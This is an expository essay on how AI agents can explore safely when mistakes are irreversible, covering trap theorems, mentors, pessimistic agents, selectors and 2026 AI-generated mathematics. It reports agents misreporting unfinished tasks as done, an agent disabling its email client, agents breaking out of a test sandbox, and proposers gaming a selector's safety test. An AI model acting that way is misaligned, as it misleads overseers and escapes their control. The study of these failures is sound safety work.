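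An agent that is certain of its goal partly resembles one with a dogmatic prior, since neither will look for a reason to change. The dogmatic agent holds a false belief that a single departure from its policy would expose, but a goal contains no predictions that could turn out false, so judging one goal better than another requires some further standard.

Agents often do have such a standard. People expect to learn more about what they care about, and an assistant is supposed to serve a workshop that knows its own wishes better than the assistant does. If the assistant decides in its first week that "good chairs" means cheap chairs, it will never have a reason to ask. If its goal is instead to provide whatever the workshop wants, and it is uncertain about the details, asking is a way to gather information, and Good's theorem applies. Such an assistant can have complete and stable preferences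 while it is still finding out which chairs to make.

Gaps in an agent's preferences are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell argued that an agent has an incentive to close them. An agent that closes them before thinking about the options may commit to a ranking that a little reflection would have improved, and it would then have no reason of its own to reopen the question.

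## How can an agent explore when some mistakes are permanent?

An agent can explore despite permanent mistakes if it tries out most actions where failure does no lasting harm, and carries out only a few of them for real. Someone or something still has to recognise the dangerous ones, because an agent that insists on testing everything itself will eventually fall into any trap that remains within its reach.

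### When a failure can't be thrown away

The case for variance depends on an agent being able to discard its failures. A bad chair design does almost no harm while it is still on paper. But if the purchasing assistant pays a fraudster or deletes the only copy of the accounts, later successes don't undo the damage.

Suppose each trial has an independent 1% chance of causing a permanent loss. The chance of getting through N trials safely is 0.99^N, which is about 90% for 10 trials and 37% for 100. An agent that runs 100 trials therefore has a 63% chance of causing the loss, however good its best trial is. To keep the total risk over 100 trials to 1%, the agent would have to cut the risk per trial to about 0.01%.

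Extra trials also bring smaller and smaller gains, while the risk keeps building up. Suppose the workshop can only test its from-scratch chair designs by selling them, and each test has a 1% chance of ruining the business, leaving it with no orders. If the agent decides in advance how many designs to test, it should test 10, for an expected 66 orders from the best one. Testing 100 designs lowers the expected figure to 32, less than the 49.5 from testing a single design.

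Agents with access to real systems already take actions of this kind. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, storage and control of a computer, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent was under pressure to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting the message, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study doesn't show how common these are. But an agent that is wrong about what it has done can't be relied on to undo its mistakes in time.

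### Why trying everything leads into traps

The simplest version of the problem has two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart beforehand. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). No learning method can guarantee a good result here without outside help or further assumptions.

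Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result, which covers every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards are between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, its performance approaches the best still possible from its current position, with probability 1. This standard is low in one respect, because an agent in a trap meets it automatically if nothing it could do would help.

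The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent never gets close to a position where it can expect the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either cause it or lose access to it, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action would have at least a certain chance, ε, of causing it.

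If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or ends up unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The word suits an autopilot, since one that couldn't crash the plane whatever it did could hardly be flying it. They accept that it doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose that every month a stranger offers the purchasing assistant a fortune in return for that month's budget. The assistant pays five times, gets nothing, and never pays again.

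1. Imagine a second world that is exactly like the real one until the sixth payment, which brings the maximum reward forever.
2. The assistant never makes a sixth payment, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second world, it passes up perfect rewards every month. Its actual rewards stay below the maximum, because there is no heaven in the real world, so its performance never approaches the best possible.
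4. A computer could simulate the second world, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. An agent with the guarantee therefore can't stop after five payments, or after any other number.

The same reasoning applies to every course of action a computer could follow, in any recognisable situation that recurs. If each attempt has at least a chance ε of causing a disaster, the probability of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. A similar theorem holds for agents that only approach the best performance on average over time, such as the Thompson sampler.

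One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent with the guarantee would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The theorem sets no time limit for the disaster, so it might come long after anyone has stopped using the agent. The theorem also assumes that the agent treats as possible every world a computer could simulate, including those in which a sixth payment to a fraudster brings an enormous reward. A developer can avoid the conclusion by giving up the guarantee. AIXI lacks the guarantee because it may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world, although it looked like a defect when exploring risked only a lost order. But an agent that stops exploring needs a source of sound beliefs about which untried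 actions are dangerous.

### Learning about dangers without meeting them

A simulation or a sealed test environment lets an agent crash a car a thousand times and learn from it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can break an arm but not a neck, and they hope the child will grow up able to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

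But a simulation contains only the traps that its builders thought of or copied from the world. Plaut and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations once they leave the lab, and models often behave unpredictably in such situations. Agents can also escape the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of the technology company Hugging Face, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

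An agent can also learn from a mentor who already behaves safely. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so it defers less and less often, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in a 10 × 10 grid with hidden rewards and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and did better than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

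Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. When Mentee acts on its own, it may still generalise badly and enter a trap. This seriously limits discovery, because Mentee can do things its mentor would never do only when it acts on its own, where it has no safety guarantee.

Mentors may also have to answer a lot of questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general an agent either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The 2025 method builds on this by having the agent ask whenever its situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. The number of questions over T steps then grows roughly as

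T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues say that it isn't ready for practical use, but that giving the agent data to learn from beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

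### Assuming the worst

An agent can also avoid dangers by acting on pessimistic estimates. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that sets aside its least likely hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst case under those that remain. A 95% pessimistic agent keeps only as many of its most likely hypotheses as it needs to cover at least 95% of its belief.

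Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a new varnish is good and worth 10, and that otherwise it is bad and worth 2. The usual varnish is worth 7. The new one is worth 9.2 on average, so an ordinary agent would buy it. A 95% pessimist has to keep both hypotheses, so it counts the new varnish as worth 2 and stays with the usual one. An 85% pessimist keeps only the more likely hypothesis and buys the new varnish.

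Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a suitable set of hypotheses and enough pessimism, the agent will very probably never cause a given kind of event unless its mentor has caused one first. The designers don't have to know how to define the event, which is useful when they can't list everything that might go wrong.

But the theorem applies to unprecedented benefits as well as disasters, so an agent cautious enough to rule out the first fatal accident may also rule out the first cure for a disease. Pessimism discourages exploration so strongly that the pessimistic agent needs a mentor to learn much at all. The calculation is also far too large for a real computer in the general case, although Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits.

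### Staying where there is a way back

A less drastic rule is to explore only through actions that the agent can probably reverse. The assistant might try any machine that the shop will take back within 30 days, and avoid custom-built ones. Cohen and colleagues review methods of this kind, including one that allows only actions from which the agent can probably return to its current state.

The agent has to know which actions it can reverse, and it may be wrong. If each action it considers reversible has a 1% chance of being permanent and ruinous, the risk of ruin over 100 of them is again 63%. An action can also be reversible in one respect but not in another. The assistant may get a refund for a trial machine, but only after its usual supplier has sold the last good one to somebody else.

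Some benefits also require an irreversible step, such as publishing a formula or giving a patient a drug. An agent that never takes such steps can still do much of the preparation, like designing the drug and testing it on cells, as long as something else decides whether to go further.

### Many proposals and one selector

The whole system can use that division of labour, with one part producing varied proposals and a selector deciding which to carry out. The workshop's agent could draw 100 chairs and build only the most promising one. The workshop would get most of the upside of variance without building the other 99. TTT-Discover works like this, since only its best attempt counts, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave invalid solutions a score of zero.

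How much this reduces the risk depends on what the selector scores. Suppose each of the 100 designs has an independent 1% chance of doing permanent harm if the workshop builds it. Building all 100 would cause harm with probability 63%. Building only the top-scoring design reduces the risk to 1% if harmfulness is unrelated to the score, and to less than 1% if harmful designs tend to score lower.

But suppose the selector ranks chairs by predicted orders, and the harmful designs use a cheap, highly flammable glue that lets the workshop undercut every rival. A harmful design will then come top whenever the batch contains one. Because the score leaves out fire risk, adding variety makes the selector more likely to choose a harmful design. The risk goes back up to 63%, and with 1,000 designs it is almost 100%.

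The workshop could add a fire test that misses one dangerous design in a hundred. The risk would fall to about 1% for a batch of 100, but return to 63% for a batch of 10,000. So a selector that is safe enough for a small search may not be for a large one. If training also rewards the proposer for high scores, the proposer may learn to produce dangerous designs that the test misses.

A selector has a further disadvantage compared with a mentor who chooses the actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise that a series of actions is dangerous, even one so complicated that the mentor would never have taken it by accident. A mentor who only approves or rejects plans loses the protection of sticking to familiar ones. A selector always lacks that protection, because people use it to get proposals they wouldn't have thought of.

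The proposals also have to be harmless until the selector has judged them. A computer program, unlike a drawing of a chair, may do damage while the selector is running it.

The system can push strongly toward one thing even if its proposers have nothing in common. Suppose it carries out the highest-scoring of 100 proposals, and does this 100 times. Each choice scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so together they total about 250. On any quality unrelated to the score, the choices are random draws, and their total is typically only about 10 above or below average. Selection alone therefore produces the steady drift that makes a coherent agent dangerous if its aim is wrong, and varying the proposals doesn't prevent it.

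The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how well a process can provide this unity. DAPLab (2026), a research group that helped build the platform for the proof, describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, which lets agents work on separate parts at the same time. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems toward one final statement in 11 days.

### Four thousand problems

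Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a failed proof normally wastes only computing time. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics, in 372 groups of results, after giving about 4,000 problems to AI agents running an unreleased model.

Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, whereas OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem used a large swarm of agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. So the run was closer to trying 4,000 different problems than to trying many strategies on one. On average, each success took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the prompt told agents to present a full solution even if the problem was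 open. That instruction encourages bluffing as well as persistence, so the reliability of the results depends heavily on how well they are checked.

Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has said it will add more. People have to check the other results by reading them. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

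The run left more than 3,600 problems without a published result. OpenAI hasn't said which problems these were, and nobody outside the company knows how many false proofs the agents produced. If every failure had been a plausible but wrong proof, a check that missed 5% of them would have let through about 180. Only three manuscripts have been withdrawn, which suggests that the checks did much better than that or that the agents rarely produced such proofs. Publishing the failures would help show which.

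A proof checker such as Lean, even a perfect one, can't determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In November, the company Physical Superintelligence published Lean code for its proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Lean accepted every step, but the code's documentation left human readers to confirm that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture, as Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) explains.

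The checks on the Riemann hypothesis later that month show how people can protect a selector. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof. The community ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. The checkers worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have affected them.

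This was possible because mathematicians can define success exactly, whereas the workshop has no such definition of a good chair. In thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, the arrangement will spread to work where a test can measure an AI's performance precisely without showing what the AI would do with more power.

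Mathematicians already worry about what the score leaves out. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medalists warned in an open letter that using open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. Lean accepts unreadable proofs as well as illuminating ones. OpenAI has promised to pay for conferences to help people understand its results, which may recover some of what the score leaves out, but nobody can go back to working on a problem as if it were still unsolved.
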